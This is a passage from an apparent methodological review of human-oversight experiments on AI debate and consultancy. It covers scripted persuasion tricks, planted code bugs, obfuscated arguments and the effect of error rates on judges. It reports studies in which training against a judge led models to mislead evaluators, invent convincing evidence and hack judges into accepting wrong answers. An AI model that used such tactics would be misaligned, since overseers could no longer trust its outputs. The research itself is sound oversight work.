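| Manipulated side | Judges | Share choosing the first speaker |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 72 | 70.8% |
| First speaker | 148 | 66.9% |
| Second speaker | 149 | 49.7% |

The 8.6 points are half the difference between 66.9% and 49.7%, because moving a trick from one speaker to the other counts its effect twice. Compared with the plain debates, though, the tricks helped only the second speaker. This may be chance, since with 72 judges the result for the plain debates is uncertain by about ten points either way, but the study can't show that the tricks help both speakers equally.

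Judges were right 63% of the time when the side accusing the real culprit spoke first, and 41% when it spoke second. Liu and colleagues interpret this as an effect of speaking order. However, they ran each story in only one order, with the culprit's accuser speaking first in two stories and second in the other two, and one pair of stories may have been harder. Among the 242 judges whose written explanations the researchers coded, accuracy ranged from 72% on one story to 29% on another. The innocent suspect in each story was the one readers had most often thought guilty, so accuracy below 50% is possible without any order effect. Running each story in both orders would have separated the two explanations.

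The two groups' combined accuracy is about 52%, hardly better than guessing. People with so little idea of the answer may be easier to sway than people who partly understand the case.

Every trick that people saw had already swayed at least one of six language models during screening, so an unscreened first attempt would probably have less effect. The screening does not inflate the estimate through luck, because the estimate came from a fresh sample of people. The screening was also lenient. In the results that Liu and colleagues published, 38 of the 64 manipulated debates passed because a single model changed its verdict, which can happen for trivial reasons in a close case.

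So the true effect of such tricks in a real debate could be smaller or larger than 8.6 points. It could be larger because the researchers screened the tricks on models, whereas a debater trained against people would look for whatever works on people. It could be smaller because the opponent's words stayed the same whether or not the trick was there. Nobody ever told the judge that the jargon was empty, and debate relies on exactly that kind of reply. There is a hint that a reply would have helped: the 30% of judges who could later identify the manipulated side had chosen it 48% of the time, against 63% for the others. (It is only a hint, because judges who notice tricks may differ in other ways.)

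Liu and colleagues instructed the model to use these tactics. They say that their results establish susceptibility but do not show how often such strategies would arise outside the laboratory.

### Errors that people plant in the AI's work

Many AI errors involve no rhetoric, only a faulty line in otherwise good work. An experimenter can collect such errors or plant them. McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) did both in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, and their results differed between collected and planted errors. They trained a model, CriticGPT, to write critiques of Python code produced by ChatGPT and compared its critiques with those of paid human reviewers. The reviewers reported a median of five years' experience with Python and spent around fifty minutes on each piece of code.

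Contractors planted errors by editing subtle bugs into ChatGPT's answers, and described each bug as if they had found it in a code review. They also checked that an AI critic missed the bug in at least one of three attempts, though the researchers did not strictly enforce this. The study also used natural errors, taken from answers that an earlier rater had marked down for a clear fault. Other contractors then compared critiques without knowing who or what had written them. They preferred the model's critiques to the human ones in 63% of cases with natural errors and more than 80% of cases with planted ones.

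A researcher who used only the planted bugs would have overestimated how much the critic model outperforms people on ordinary mistakes. McAleese and colleagues report that the planted bugs were, on average, more severe and harder for people to find. The critic had also trained mostly on planted bugs, which gave it an advantage unrelated to their difficulty. The comparison does not separate these two explanations, which have different implications for oversight.

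The natural errors are not a fair sample either. Somebody had already caught every one of them, so the set leaves out the errors that raters missed, which an oversight experiment needs most. CriticGPT found hundreds of such errors in ChatGPT training data that raters had called flawless. Models have also improved a great deal since 2024, so their remaining errors are probably subtler. That would bring natural errors closer to the planted ones in difficulty.

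Planting errors still has advantages. The experimenter knows where the error is and can score a judge on finding it. Many natural answers contain no serious fault, so an experimenter who relies on them pays for many uninformative reviews. Raters also agreed more often about a critique's quality when they had a description of a known bug.

The main danger is that the edit gives the error away, for instance by changing the style. Judges would then detect tampering, which real AI errors don't involve. McAleese and colleagues checked for this by training models to tell edited code from unedited code. Small models struggled, although larger ones did better. Anyone who plants errors can run a similar check with people. If they can pick out the altered outputs without understanding them, the study needs new altered outputs.

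### People playing the AI

A script contains only the tactics the researcher has thought of. Liu and colleagues took their tactics from published lists of known biases and dropped the biases that were hard to exploit through text. A person who wants to win isn't limited to such a list.

In Barnes and Christiano's physics debates, the dishonest debaters were free to argue as they liked, and they found two ways to win that depended more on the structure of debate than on any known bias.

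One was ambiguous language. Suppose a debater says one object is "heavier" than another, meaning that it has more mass. Two turns later, after the opponent has built a reply on that claim, the debater treats "heavier" as if it had meant "denser". The judge sees two people who seem to contradict each other about a fact, and has to reread the transcript to discover that one of them changed the meaning of a word.

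The other was the long argument with a flaw that nobody can locate, often called an obfuscated argument. In a fifty-step argument with one wrong step, the honest debater knows that the conclusion is false and that some step must fail, but she cannot tell which. If she picks one at random, she has a 2% chance of being right, and the judge who checks it will usually find nothing wrong. In the single-pixel image debate, by contrast, the honest side could always see where to point. Even an unbiased and patient judge would have trouble with an obfuscated argument, so a researcher who scripted debates from a catalogue of human biases would have had no reason to include one.

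When people debate without a script, the debates differ in many ways, so when the liar wins, the researcher can suggest a reason but cannot easily isolate it. It makes sense to let people discover a tactic in free play first, then script it into some debates and not others, with an opponent who can respond to it.

Finding people who can play the dishonest role is hard because experts are often bad at lying about their own subject, though Irving and Askell say law, politics and philosophy may be exceptions. The honest debater needs skill too. If the liar has years of competitive debating experience and the honest expert has none, a win for the liar is weak evidence about a debate between two equally capable AI systems. Swapping the same people between the honest and dishonest roles helps because differences in general skill then even out over many debates.

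### Prompting a model and selecting its best arguments

Prompting a model to defend an assigned answer is much cheaper than hiring debaters, and the tactics are the model's own. But a single prompted argument doesn't show whether the model could have produced a more convincing lie. A model trained to be truthful may also defend a falsehood weakly.

Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, dealt with this by selecting for persuasiveness. The judge answered questions about QuALITY stories without seeing the stories. For each debater's turn, GPT-4-Turbo wrote sixteen versions of the argument, and a second copy of the model, prompted to predict what a judge would find persuasive, picked the best (best-of-16 sampling). Neither step used the answer key, so the selection favoured arguments that seemed convincing, whether or not they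 were true.

They recruited 30 people as judges and kept 21 after a test phase. They chose those who agreed with one another and explained their verdicts well, to avoid using the answer key to select judges. These judges were right 88% of the time after a debate and 78% after a consultancy, compared with 60% for people who saw only the question and the two answers.

The part of the study that bears most directly on Irving and Askell's question used model judges. Twenty debaters of varying strength argued against one another, and Khan and colleagues rated them on the Elo scale used in chess. If two debaters have ratings *E*₁ and *E*₂, the first wins with probability

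1 / (1 + 10^((*E*₂ − *E*₁)/400))

so a lead of 100 points corresponds to winning 64% of the time. Each debater received one rating for defending correct answers and another for defending incorrect ones. The difference between them measures how much it helps to have the truth on one's side.

That advantage grew as the debaters became more persuasive, and judges of debates became more accurate. In consultancy, judges became less accurate as the adviser became more persuasive. A study with a single, weak adversary could therefore have found the two protocols about equal and missed that the gap between them widens as the adversary improves. This is a strong reason to test adversaries at several levels of strength whenever the budget allows.

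Khan and colleagues did not test the strongest possible adversary. Best-of-16 sampling mainly brings out tactics that the model already uses fairly often. If a model uses a tactic in a fraction *p* of its arguments, the chance that the tactic appears anywhere among sixteen attempts is at most 16*p*. A tactic used once in 10,000 arguments can therefore appear in at most 16 in 10,000 selected ones, however well it works. An obfuscated argument that takes planning over several turns would probably be too rare to show up. Selection also relied on a model's judgement of what is persuasive, so the human judges saw arguments that nobody had optimised against people.

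### Training against the judge

Training can go further than selection, because each success makes the behaviour that produced it more likely on the next attempt. It also most closely matches the worry behind these experiments, which is that developers who reward a model for human approval will get one that misleads people to win it.

Wen and colleagues also ran the reading task with a reward model built from ordinary users' preferences rather than from judgements of similar arguments, and they ran a programming task. The accuracy figures below are 100% minus the error rates they report.

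| Task and source of reward | Time limit | Evaluators' accuracy, before and after training | Wrong outputs accepted, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, judgements of similar arguments | 3 minutes | 57.1%, 41.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Reading, general user preferences | 3 minutes | 59.2%, 51.8% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Programming, two simple tests | 10 minutes | 68.7%, 54.3% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

After training, models argued for wrong answers more consistently and invented more convincing evidence. Their incorrect programs became harder to read but still passed the tests evaluators wrote. The time limits will have made evaluators easier to mislead. Khan and colleagues, by contrast, had told their judges to do their best and set no time limit.

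These results now call for considerable caution. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll review the code and experiments and report major bugs that made the training setup unrealistic and highly prone to reward hacking. When they corrected the problems in one experiment, they found no evidence for the original claims. They do not dispute that optimising for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead.

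The faults they describe are in the training, so the evaluators may well have accepted more wrong outputs, as reported. But that result no longer supports a conclusion about ordinary RLHF. Even without the bugs, the programming experiment did not closely resemble natural training. Evaluators in a pilot had checked programs with two or three simple tests, so the researchers rewarded the model for passing the two simplest tests available. A model trained on that reward will produce programs that pass simple tests and fail harder ones, and evaluators who rely on simple tests will approve them.

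Wen and colleagues also tested a detector that reads a model's internal activity. It recognised faulty programs almost perfectly when they came from a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to misbehave, but it did little better than guessing on the programs from their own study. The doubts about the training apply to this result too, but it raises the possibility that a safeguard that works on planted misbehaviour will fail on misbehaviour that nobody designed.

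In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, Wang (October 2026) ran a cleaner version of the training experiment, but with models instead of people as judges. Wang trained two small models on school mathematics problems, using a frozen judge's confidence that the final answer was correct as the reward. The judge never saw the right answer. When the smaller model trained against a mid-sized judge, the share of its held-out answers that the judge accepted rose from 57% to 91%, while the share that was correct fell from 33% to 25%. With the smallest judge that this model trained against, acceptance reached 100% and accuracy fell to 2%. A stronger judge accepted one wrong solution that set out every step properly but added 5, 8 and 28 to get 31 instead of 41.

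Wang also trained the same models with the true answers as the reward, and any experiment of this kind should include that comparison. Without it, flat accuracy might mean only that the model had nothing more to learn or that the training run was too short. True answers raised the larger model's accuracy by 5.4 points, while training against the judges brought no detectable gain, so the judges' errors caused the flat accuracy. Even true answers didn't detectably improve the smaller model, so its flat accuracy is weak evidence about the judges.

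The models misled stronger judges less thoroughly. Kenton and colleagues had suggested that such exploitation gets worse when the judge is weaker than the model in training, but in two comparisons that Wang had specified beforehand, the judge was misled sooner in the pair where it had the larger advantage over the model. Twelve pairings of model and judge are too few to settle whether the judge's own skill or the gap matters more. Still, the results give anyone designing a human study a reason to measure, before training starts, how well the judges can tell right answers from wrong ones.

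Running the same experiment with people would be extremely slow. Wang used 64 answers per training step and at least 150 steps, so even a short run would need 9,600 verdicts. At three minutes a verdict, that is 480 hours of judging. Researchers therefore train the model against a stand-in for human judges and bring in people at the end, as Wen and colleagues did. The people then see whatever fooled the stand-in. Even if it doesn't fool them, a model trained directly against people might have found something that did.

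### Possibility, cause and frequency

Each way of producing the AI's behaviour supports a different kind of claim.

| Source of the behaviour | Claim it can support | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| Scripted tricks (Liu and colleagues) | A given tactic changes verdicts | Whether an AI system would use it |
| Planted errors (McAleese and colleagues) | Judges can or cannot find faults of a known kind | Whether natural faults resemble them |
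| People playing the AI (Barnes and Christiano) | A winning dishonest strategy exists | Which feature of it won, and whether training would find it |
| Prompted or selected arguments (Khan and colleagues) | Judges cope with a model of a given persuasiveness | Rare or planned tactics |
| Training against a judge (Wang) | Optimising for approval produces misleading outputs | Whether the result carries over to people and to developers' actual training |

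One clear example is enough to show that something is possible, but a causal claim needs a comparison in which only the suspected cause changes. Testing a scripted trick means running the same debate with and without it, and testing the effect of a training reward means repeating the same training run with a different reward.

None of these studies measures how often errors occur, which is harder. That requires a random sample of outputs from a system in ordinary use and a way to find the errors that reviewers overlook. One approach comes from ecology, where researchers estimate the size of an animal population by catching two samples and counting the animals that appear in both. If one reviewer finds 40 errors, another working independently finds 30, and 20 of these are the same, the estimated total is 40 × 30 ÷ 20 = 60. The reviewers have found 50 between them, so about ten remain. The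 method assumes that an error one reviewer misses is no harder than average for the other to find. Misleading errors will tend to fool both reviewers, so the estimate is probably too low, and it is least reliable for these errors, which matter most.

Multiplying how often debaters use a tactic by how far it moves verdicts shows how much the tactic matters at present. If a debater uses a trick in 2% of debates and the trick moves verdicts by 8.6 points, it changes fewer than two verdicts in a thousand. Further training would raise that 2%, however, because a trick that wins more often earns more reward. A low frequency today is therefore weak reassurance about a system still in training if a scripted experiment has already shown that the trick works.

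## How often the AI should be wrong: balanced against realistic error rates

Once researchers have convincing wrong answers, they have to decide how many right ones to mix in. In most consultancy experiments, the adviser is wrong half the time. Researchers then learn equally about how judges treat right and wrong answers, and a judge who accepts everything scores only 50%. If the AI is wrong 2% of the time, the same judge scores 98%, and few judges could do better by evaluating the answers.

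AI systems in ordinary use are often wrong far less than half the time. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) cites hallucinations in 1.47% of cases and omissions in 3.45% for clinical summaries written by language models. A doctor who has read fifty sound summaries in a row has good reason to trust the next one. If half the summaries in an experiment are wrong, she loses that reason and will be more suspicious than she would be at work.

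The realistic error rate is the rate among the outputs a person sees, which can differ from the AI's overall error rate. AISI expects that audits of AI systems will usually start with automated filters, and that a person will then confirm any costly action. Suppose the AI is wrong 1% of the time, and a filter flags 80% of the wrong outputs and 5% of the right ones. About 14% of the flagged outputs are then wrong, so 14% would be a realistic rate for a person who reviews only flagged outputs, while 1% would be realistic for a person who reads everything.

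### Assigned and open consultancy

Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, used ordinary (assigned) consultancy to simulate a worst case of RLHF, in which the people giving feedback cannot tell right answers from wrong ones. They also tested open consultancy, with Gemini Pro 1.5 as the adviser. The adviser chose the right answer on 88% of questions about a text hidden from the judge, 84% of text questions with nothing hidden and 71% of questions with images.

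The judges, who were also language models, did well when the adviser was right and badly when it was wrong. In open debate, where an opponent argued for the other answer, judges caught many more of the wrong answers but also rejected more of the right ones.

When one protocol leads judges to accept more right answers and another leads them to reject more wrong ones, the AI's error rate alone can decide which protocol looks better. Suppose judges accept 95% of right answers and reject 20% of wrong ones under the first protocol, and accept 80% and reject 60% under the second, however often the AI is wrong. At a 50% error rate, judges are correct on 70% of answers under the second protocol and 57.5% under the first. At 12%, the first protocol has the higher accuracy, 86% to 77.6%. The two tie at an error rate of about 27%.

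Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025) object in *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms* that assigned consultancy is too weak a baseline. If debate beats it, that shows only that hearing both sides is better than hearing one side that is wrong half of the time. This is worth knowing, but it doesn't help anyone find the best protocol. They also object to open consultancy, because its results depend on how honest today's models are. On a sample of school mathematics problems, Claude 3.5 Sonnet chose to argue for the correct answer over 90% of the time, so a judge who always believed it would score over 90% while providing no oversight.

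They propose measuring how much better an AI does by arguing for the truth:

agent score difference = log *p*ₜ − log *p*𝒻

Here *p*ₜ is the probability the judge assigns to the true answer after an AI has argued for it, and *p*𝒻 is the probability she assigns to the false answer after an AI has argued for that. If these are 0.8 and 0.6, the difference between their natural logarithms is about 0.29. A judge who believes everything gives a difference of zero, however often the AI is right. In a small test with 100 questions and one model as the judge, debate scored highest of the protocols, and consultancy scored lower than letting the judge answer alone.

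This measure solves the scoring problem because its formula does not include the AI's error rate. But the two probabilities come from people's judgments, so the score will still depend on the error rate if the judges' expectations about it affect how they judge.

Roger (2024), in *Open consultancy*, argues for the open version. He assumes that developers train the adviser to be as convincing as possible. If the truth is easier to argue for than a falsehood, even an adviser with bad intentions earns more reward by choosing the truth. If a falsehood is more convincing on some question, an adviser that wants to mislead will choose it every time, whereas an adviser in assigned consultancy would be given the right side half the time. Roger replies that anyone who knew this about a question should toss a coin instead of asking an AI. However, it is difficult to know which questions are like this.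 One commenter on the post doubted that the truth is easier to argue for when no opponent argues back, since an AI can write a plausible case that the square root of 3 is rational and another that it is irrational, and a non-expert might accept either.

A researcher who had worked on debate and consultancy experiments defended the 50% split in another comment. If judges can reach 90% accuracy by deferring, protocols can differ only in the last ten percentage points, so an effect is harder to see. Starting every protocol from 50% also makes their final accuracies directly comparable. The commenter added that a fair comparison for open consultancy would be a form of debate in which the AI also chooses its answer. Roger agreed that assigned consultancy is useful for researchers trying to improve debate, but still thought that anyone asking how best to use an untrusted expert should compare debate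 with the strongest alternative.

Both positions seem reasonable because they concern different questions. Making the AI wrong half the time is a sensitive test of whether a protocol helps judges tell right answers from wrong ones, but it gives a poor estimate of how much developers would gain by using the protocol with a model that is usually right.

The two versions also differ in which answers are wrong. An AI that chooses its own answer tends to be wrong on hard questions, while random assignment spreads wrong answers evenly over easy and hard questions. Kenton and colleagues suggest this explains why, when the adviser was wrong, judges did worse in open consultancy, where the AI chooses, than in the assigned version. An assigned 50% split can therefore make wrong answers easier to catch as well as more common.

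### Two experiments with a model that is right three times in four

*Confirmation bias*, by Gabriel Recchia and colleagues, reports two experiments with an error rate between these extremes. The model was right on 75% of the questions, and judges knew that it was correct "most of the time, but not all of the time".

In the first experiment, 192 people recruited online each answered four questions, one on each of the study's specialist subjects, which included surgery and contract law. The researchers had recorded GPT-3.5's direct answers beforehand and gave every judge three questions it had answered correctly and one it had not. Judges gave a first answer, chatted with the model, and answered again. The instructions taught them the cross-examining tactics that participants in Bowman and colleagues' study had reported using. Half of the judges also read an argument for each answer before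 the chat. Separately, half learned that they could earn £6 if an AI system imitating their questioning became substantially more accurate.

With the model's help, judges were right 71% of the time (95% confidence interval 68 to 74), significantly below the 75% they would have scored by accepting the model's recorded answers. Judges who read arguments for both answers scored 73% and the others 69%, but the arguments had no significant benefit in the planned analysis. Knowing about the bonus also had no detectable effect, but this was a weak test of incentives because the bonus depended on how well an AI could copy a judge's questions, and nobody earned it.

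When the model's recorded answer was wrong, judges who had read both arguments did better than the other judges (p < .001). This result matters most for oversight, but Recchia and colleagues call it exploratory because they had not planned the analysis in advance. It fits what Kenton and colleagues found with model judges. Overall, the judges who had read both arguments stated less accurate probabilities, because the other judges trusted the model more and the model was usually right. If the model had been wrong half the time, the more trusting judges might well have been the less accurate group.

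Letting judges talk to the model live also made the error rate less clear. Judges gave the right answer in 72 of the conversations about questions the model had originally got wrong. In 20 of these, the model now supported the correct answer and did not openly contradict itself later, so the judge had no error to catch. In 40 others, judges drew out contradictions or pieced together useful information.

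For the second experiment, the researchers fixed the model's answers in advance. They hired 106 freelancers in the United Kingdom as judges, who each worked through 48 questions on the same subjects over several weeks. Judges first gave a probability for each answer, then read GPT-4's written answer and gave another. They then researched the question online for about 20 minutes, without generative AI, and gave a final probability. Half of the judges also received six questions from GPT-4 that they could research to check its answer.

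The research questions did not help. Judges who had them were right 73% of the time, and those who didn't were right 74% of the time (p = 0.19). The sample was large enough to give a 90% chance of detecting an improvement of about 8 points. Among the 67 people in the first wave, those with the research questions did slightly worse (72% against 74%, p = 0.027). This disadvantage disappeared in the second wave of 39 people, who earned $15 for each correct answer and had different instructions. Experts reviewed the research questions for the twelve answers GPT-4 got wrong and thought only 39% of those questions were likely to lead a non-expert towards the truth.

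Doing research made judges more confident in the model's answer even when it was wrong, including in the second wave, despite the bonuses. Some judges wrote that they had looked for something that contradicted the AI, found nothing, and took this as confirmation. One judge, unable to settle a legal question, sided with the model because "more often than not, AI is correct". This is a sensible use of the error rate, but judges who do this will accept every error the model makes on questions they can't settle.

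Recchia and colleagues attribute the rise in confidence to confirmation bias. A judge who updated correctly on informative evidence should, on average, become less confident in a wrong answer, so the rise suggests that something went wrong. But there were only twelve wrong answers, all to questions that GPT-4 had failed despite its extensive training data, and online sources may have been misleading on the same questions. A separate group of ten people who researched the questions without seeing GPT-4's answers also scored 73%, but the group was too small to settle the matter and was not randomly assigned.

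The experiments also cannot show that the 75% figure caused the deference, because nobody judged the same answers at another error rate. More practically, Recchia and colleagues recommend open consultancy as a baseline for testing new protocols. They knew of no published test with human judges and a frontier model as the adviser in which a protocol had beaten it.

### How rare errors reduce precision

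The first experiment had 192 × 4 = 768 judgements, of which 192 were about questions the model got wrong. The standard error of a detection rate *p* estimated from *n* judgements is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). With *p* near 50% and *n* = 192, it is about 3.6 percentage points. If the model were wrong less often, fewer of the 768 judgements would be about wrong answers, so they would give much less information about how often people detect them.

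| Error rate | Judgements on wrong answers, out of 768 | Standard error of the detection rate | Total judgements needed for 192 on wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 384 | 2.6 points | 384 |
| 25% | 192 | 3.6 points | 768 |
| 5% | 38 | 8 points | 3,840 |
| 1% | 8 | 18 points | 19,200 |

These figures don't account for clustering (judgements by the same person or about the same question tend to resemble each other), so the true uncertainty is larger. Judges in the first experiment spent a median of about seven minutes on each question. At that pace, 19,200 judgements would take 2,240 hours, with nearly all of that time spent on correct answers. A researcher comparing two protocols would need that many judgements for each.

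### Separating discernment from suspicion

An obvious way to save money is to oversample errors. The researcher makes half of the outputs wrong, measures how judges treat each kind, and calculates what would happen at the real rate. For this she needs the hit rate *H*, the share of wrong outputs that judges reject, and the false-alarm rate *F*, the share of right outputs that they reject. Predicted accuracy at error rate *e* is then

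(1 − *e*)(1 − *F*) + *eH*

If judges reject 70% of wrong outputs and 20% of right ones, the formula gives 75% accuracy at a 50% error rate and about 80% at 2%. But at 2%, only about 7% of the outputs they reject would be wrong. Judges who discovered this would probably start rejecting less, which would change *H* and *F*, so reweighting is valid only if judges behave the same way at both error rates.

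Signal detection theory describes how their behaviour might change. It assumes that each output gives the judge some impression of how wrong it looks, and that she rejects it when the impression passes a threshold. Two measures describe her:

- sensitivity, *d*′ = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*)
- criterion, *c* = −½[*z*(*H*) + *z*(*F*)]

The function *z* converts a proportion into a position on the standard normal curve, so *z*(50%) = 0, *z*(84%) is about 1 and *z*(16%) is about −1. Sensitivity, *d*′, measures how well a judge tells wrong outputs from right ones. The criterion, *c*, measures how reluctant she is to reject outputs, and is positive when she leans towards accepting them. A judge who rejects 84% of wrong outputs and 16% of right ones has *d*′ = 2 and *c* = 0. If she merely becomes more trusting, both rejection rates fall and *d*′ stays the same.

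The results of Recchia and colleagues' first experiment allow a rough calculation. Judges gave the right answer to 72 of the 192 questions that the model had got wrong, a hit rate of 37.5%. Their overall accuracy of 71% then implies that they departed from the model's answer on about 18% of the questions it had got right. This gives a *d*′ of about 0.6 and a *c* of about 0.6, so they had some ability to spot errors and some reluctance to act on it. (The 20 conversations in which the model supported the right answer make the hit rate look better than it was.)

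If impressions of right and wrong outputs follow normal curves with equal spread, the criterion that gives the highest accuracy is

*c* = ln[(1 − *e*)/*e*] ÷ *d*′

With *d*′ at 0.6 and an error rate of 25%, the best criterion is about 1.8. A judge using it would reject only 6% of wrong answers and 2% of right ones, and score 75.3%, against 75% for accepting everything. At a 50% error rate, the best criterion is zero, and the same judge would score 62%, against 50% for accepting everything. So judges who fail to beat a model that is usually right may still have some ability to recognise its errors, because overall accuracy is a poor measure of that ability when errors are uncommon.

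Accuracy may also be the wrong goal. If missing a wrong answer is three times as bad as rejecting a right one, the best criterion at a 25% error rate is back at zero. An experimenter who wants judges to be vigilant has to tell them how bad each kind of mistake is, because a judge who only tries to be right as often as possible should mostly defer to the AI.

### People miss more errors when errors are rare

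Research on visual search gives good reason to expect that judges behave differently at different error rates. Wolfe and colleagues (2005) asked people to look for targets in images and varied how often a target was present. People missed 7% of targets when half of the images contained one and 30% when only 1% did, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*. A researcher who had measured misses at 50% prevalence and reweighted the results to 1% would have expected a miss rate of 7% instead of 30%.

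Researchers have since found this low-prevalence effect with road hazards, skin lesions, mammograms and images of baggage. Even trained radiologists and airport screeners are susceptible, according to *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*.

Competing explanations of the effect have different consequences for reweighting. *No evidence of attentional prioritization for threatening targets in visual search* describes it as a shift in criterion that leaves people detecting only the most obvious or typical targets. If only the criterion moves, *d*′ from a balanced experiment still applies at low error rates, and the researcher only needs to measure how far the criterion moves. But Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, compared searches at 10% and 50% prevalence among 60 people and attribute most of the misses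 to lapses of attention. A judge who has stopped paying attention can't tell right outputs from wrong ones at any threshold, so her sensitivity would fall as well.

Finding a shape in an image is very different from spending seven minutes assessing a legal argument. A slower task may lead to fewer hasty "nothing here" responses, but it also gives people more time to get bored, and they may skip checks to save effort. The effect probably runs in the same direction when people judge AI outputs, but its size might differ, so nobody should use the jump from 7% to 30% as a correction factor.

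### Designs between the two extremes

The simplest compromise is to tell judges the error rate, so that they at least share the same expectation and the researcher knows what it is. A vague phrase such as "most of the time" could mean 60% to one judge and 95% to another. But knowing the rate does not prevent misses. Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026), in *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, analyse an experiment in which students classified images of white blood cells as cancerous or non-cancerous. Before each block, the students learned what share of the images would be cancerous. When it was 10%, they missed 51.1% of the cancerous cells on average. Majority votes of seven judges missed slightly more than individuals did, because voting amplifies whatever answer most people already favour.

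An announced error rate can also conflict with what judges go on to see. Epping and colleagues ran a field experiment on a platform where people label medical images. In every group, 20% of the unlabelled images showed cancerous cells. Mixed in with these were images with known answers, on which people received feedback, and 20% of those showed cancerous cells for some groups and 50% for others. People in the 50% groups missed fewer of the cancerous cells in the unlabelled images. So practice questions with feedback can undo a carefully chosen error rate. If half of the AI's answers in the practice questions are wrong, judges may start the main task expecting many more errors than it contains.

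Varying the error rate between groups measures its effect directly. One group might judge a set of answers in which 50% are wrong, and another a set in which 10% are wrong. Both sets would contain the same wrong answers, so that their difficulty doesn't change. Getting 192 judgements on wrong answers in each group takes 384 + 1,920 = 2,304 judgements in total. The researcher can then compare sensitivity (*d*′) and response bias (*c*) between the groups. If only *c* differs, she has some grounds for running the rest of her experiments at 50%, though she still has to guess what happens below 10%. A protocol could also change how strongly judges react to the rate, so ideally she would test each protocol at both rates.

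Recording how much people check also helps. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) describes a test in which an AI reviewer checks short financial briefs that contain either no error or one planted wrong figure. The experimenter can set the error rate and tell the reviewer what it is. The reviewer has to look up company figures one line at a time, so the number of lookups shows how much it checked. An experiment with people could likewise count the sources they open. Researchers could then see whether people check less as errors become rarer, even when the answers are correct, as most are at low error rates.

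Long runs of natural outputs with a few planted errors come closest to real work. For example, if 96 judges each review 100 outputs, two of which contain planted errors, the experiment yields 9,600 judgements, 192 of them on known errors. Even experts may miss many errors. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) cites a study in which physicians reviewing AI-drafted messages to patients caught only about a quarter to a third of the planted errors.

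The natural outputs in such a run will contain some errors, so when a judge rejects one, someone has to check whether she found a real fault that the researcher missed before counting it as a false alarm. Planting errors also raises the error rate slightly, and telling judges that they caught or missed one may change how they treat the rest. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven attempts by Wolfe and colleagues to reduce the low-prevalence effect. Only adding bursts of frequent targets with feedback worked, and it also increased false alarms. An employer might accept more false alarms to keep reviewers alert, but a researcher who wants to know how people behave when errors are rare should withhold feedback until the run is over.

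## Who judges, and under what conditions

How many errors people catch also depends on who they are and how they work. Researchers can hire crowd workers, who do short paid tasks online. They can also train a smaller group of judges and keep them for months, or pay experts in the subject. The people who supervise AI systems are just as varied, from professional reviewers to users who click thumbs-up under a chatbot's reply.

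### Crowd workers, trained judges and experts

In a Google DeepMind fact-checking project, crowd workers from the research recruitment site Prolific checked whether sentences written by Google's Gemini were accurate. Bridgers, Jain and colleagues (2024) introduced the project in a post, *Human-AI Complementarity*, and Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) published the full results in a paper with the same title. In the first wave, the researchers advertised 800 hours of work, and 475 people took part, each completing about 25 ratings an hour. Xu and Malkin (2026), in *A Penny for Your Prompts*, paid survey participants $15 an hour. At that rate, each rating would cost 60 cents and 800 hours would cost $12,000, before platform fees.

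Fewer raters are available than the size of these sites suggests. In the second wave, Jain and colleagues compared ten versions of the task and split their raters into ten separate groups so that nobody would see more than one version. Each group had only about 80 active members. They advertised 256 hours of work per group, but after three days they had an average of 185 hours per group. Keeping the groups separate therefore left them with over a quarter less data than they had planned for.

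By the third wave, the raters had more practice, and those working without AI help were right 82.7% of the time, up from 75.1% in the first. Practice may not explain the whole gain. Raters completed about 13 ratings an hour in the third wave, roughly half as many as in the first, so they may have taken more care, though that average includes versions with extra material to read. Weaker raters may also have dropped out. At the same hourly pay, the slower pace raised the cost of each rating to about $1.15, nearly twice the cost in the first wave.

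Irving and Askell hope that training could go much further. In *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* they point to research on "superforecasters", amateurs who predicted world events better than many professionals, and to evidence that brief training in probability still improved forecasts a year or two later. They suggest a similar search for "superjudges". But a judge of AI outputs, unlike a forecaster, may never find out whether she was right.

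Experts have knowledge that other judges can't quickly be taught, but they are scarce and slow. McAleese and colleagues hired programmers who took around fifty minutes per review. At an assumed $100 an hour, a review would cost $83, as much as 138 ratings by novice fact-checkers. Experts are also better suited to writing the answer key than to being tested against it. Jain and colleagues took their correct answers from raters specially trained in fact-checking, and using the same people as judges would have measured little more than their consistency. Knowing a subject also may not make someone good at weighing arguments about it. Irving and Askell mention evidence that expert political forecasters can do worse than non-experts.

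| | Crowd workers | Trained long-term judges | Experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price | About 60 cents for a quick rating at $15 an hour | $15 per correct answer in one of Recchia and colleagues' groups | About $83 for a fifty-minute review at an assumed $100 an hour |
| Supply | Hundreds within days, fewer if each may see only one version | 19 in the study by Michael and colleagues | Often a handful, such as the ten students in Wen and colleagues' programming task |
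| Attention | Uneven, so researchers need checks | Easier to monitor, but long projects can become routine | Usually careful, but short of time |
| Skill | Low at first | Improves, perhaps only on the trained task | High in the subject, uncertain at judging arguments |
| Closest real supervisors | Casual labellers | A company's own labelling and review staff | Reviewers of code, medicine or research |

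### Copying the workplace, or asking it to copy the experiment

Experimenters usually gain ecological validity by making the experiment more like the setting it is about. *Of Course I Wouldn't Do That in Real Life* (Lew, Nguyen and colleagues, 2011) discusses this for experiments on computer interfaces and describes a team that tested a mobile medical device both in a hospital and in a laboratory decorated to look like one. The team found more of the important problems in the laboratory than in the hospital, and kept control of the conditions.

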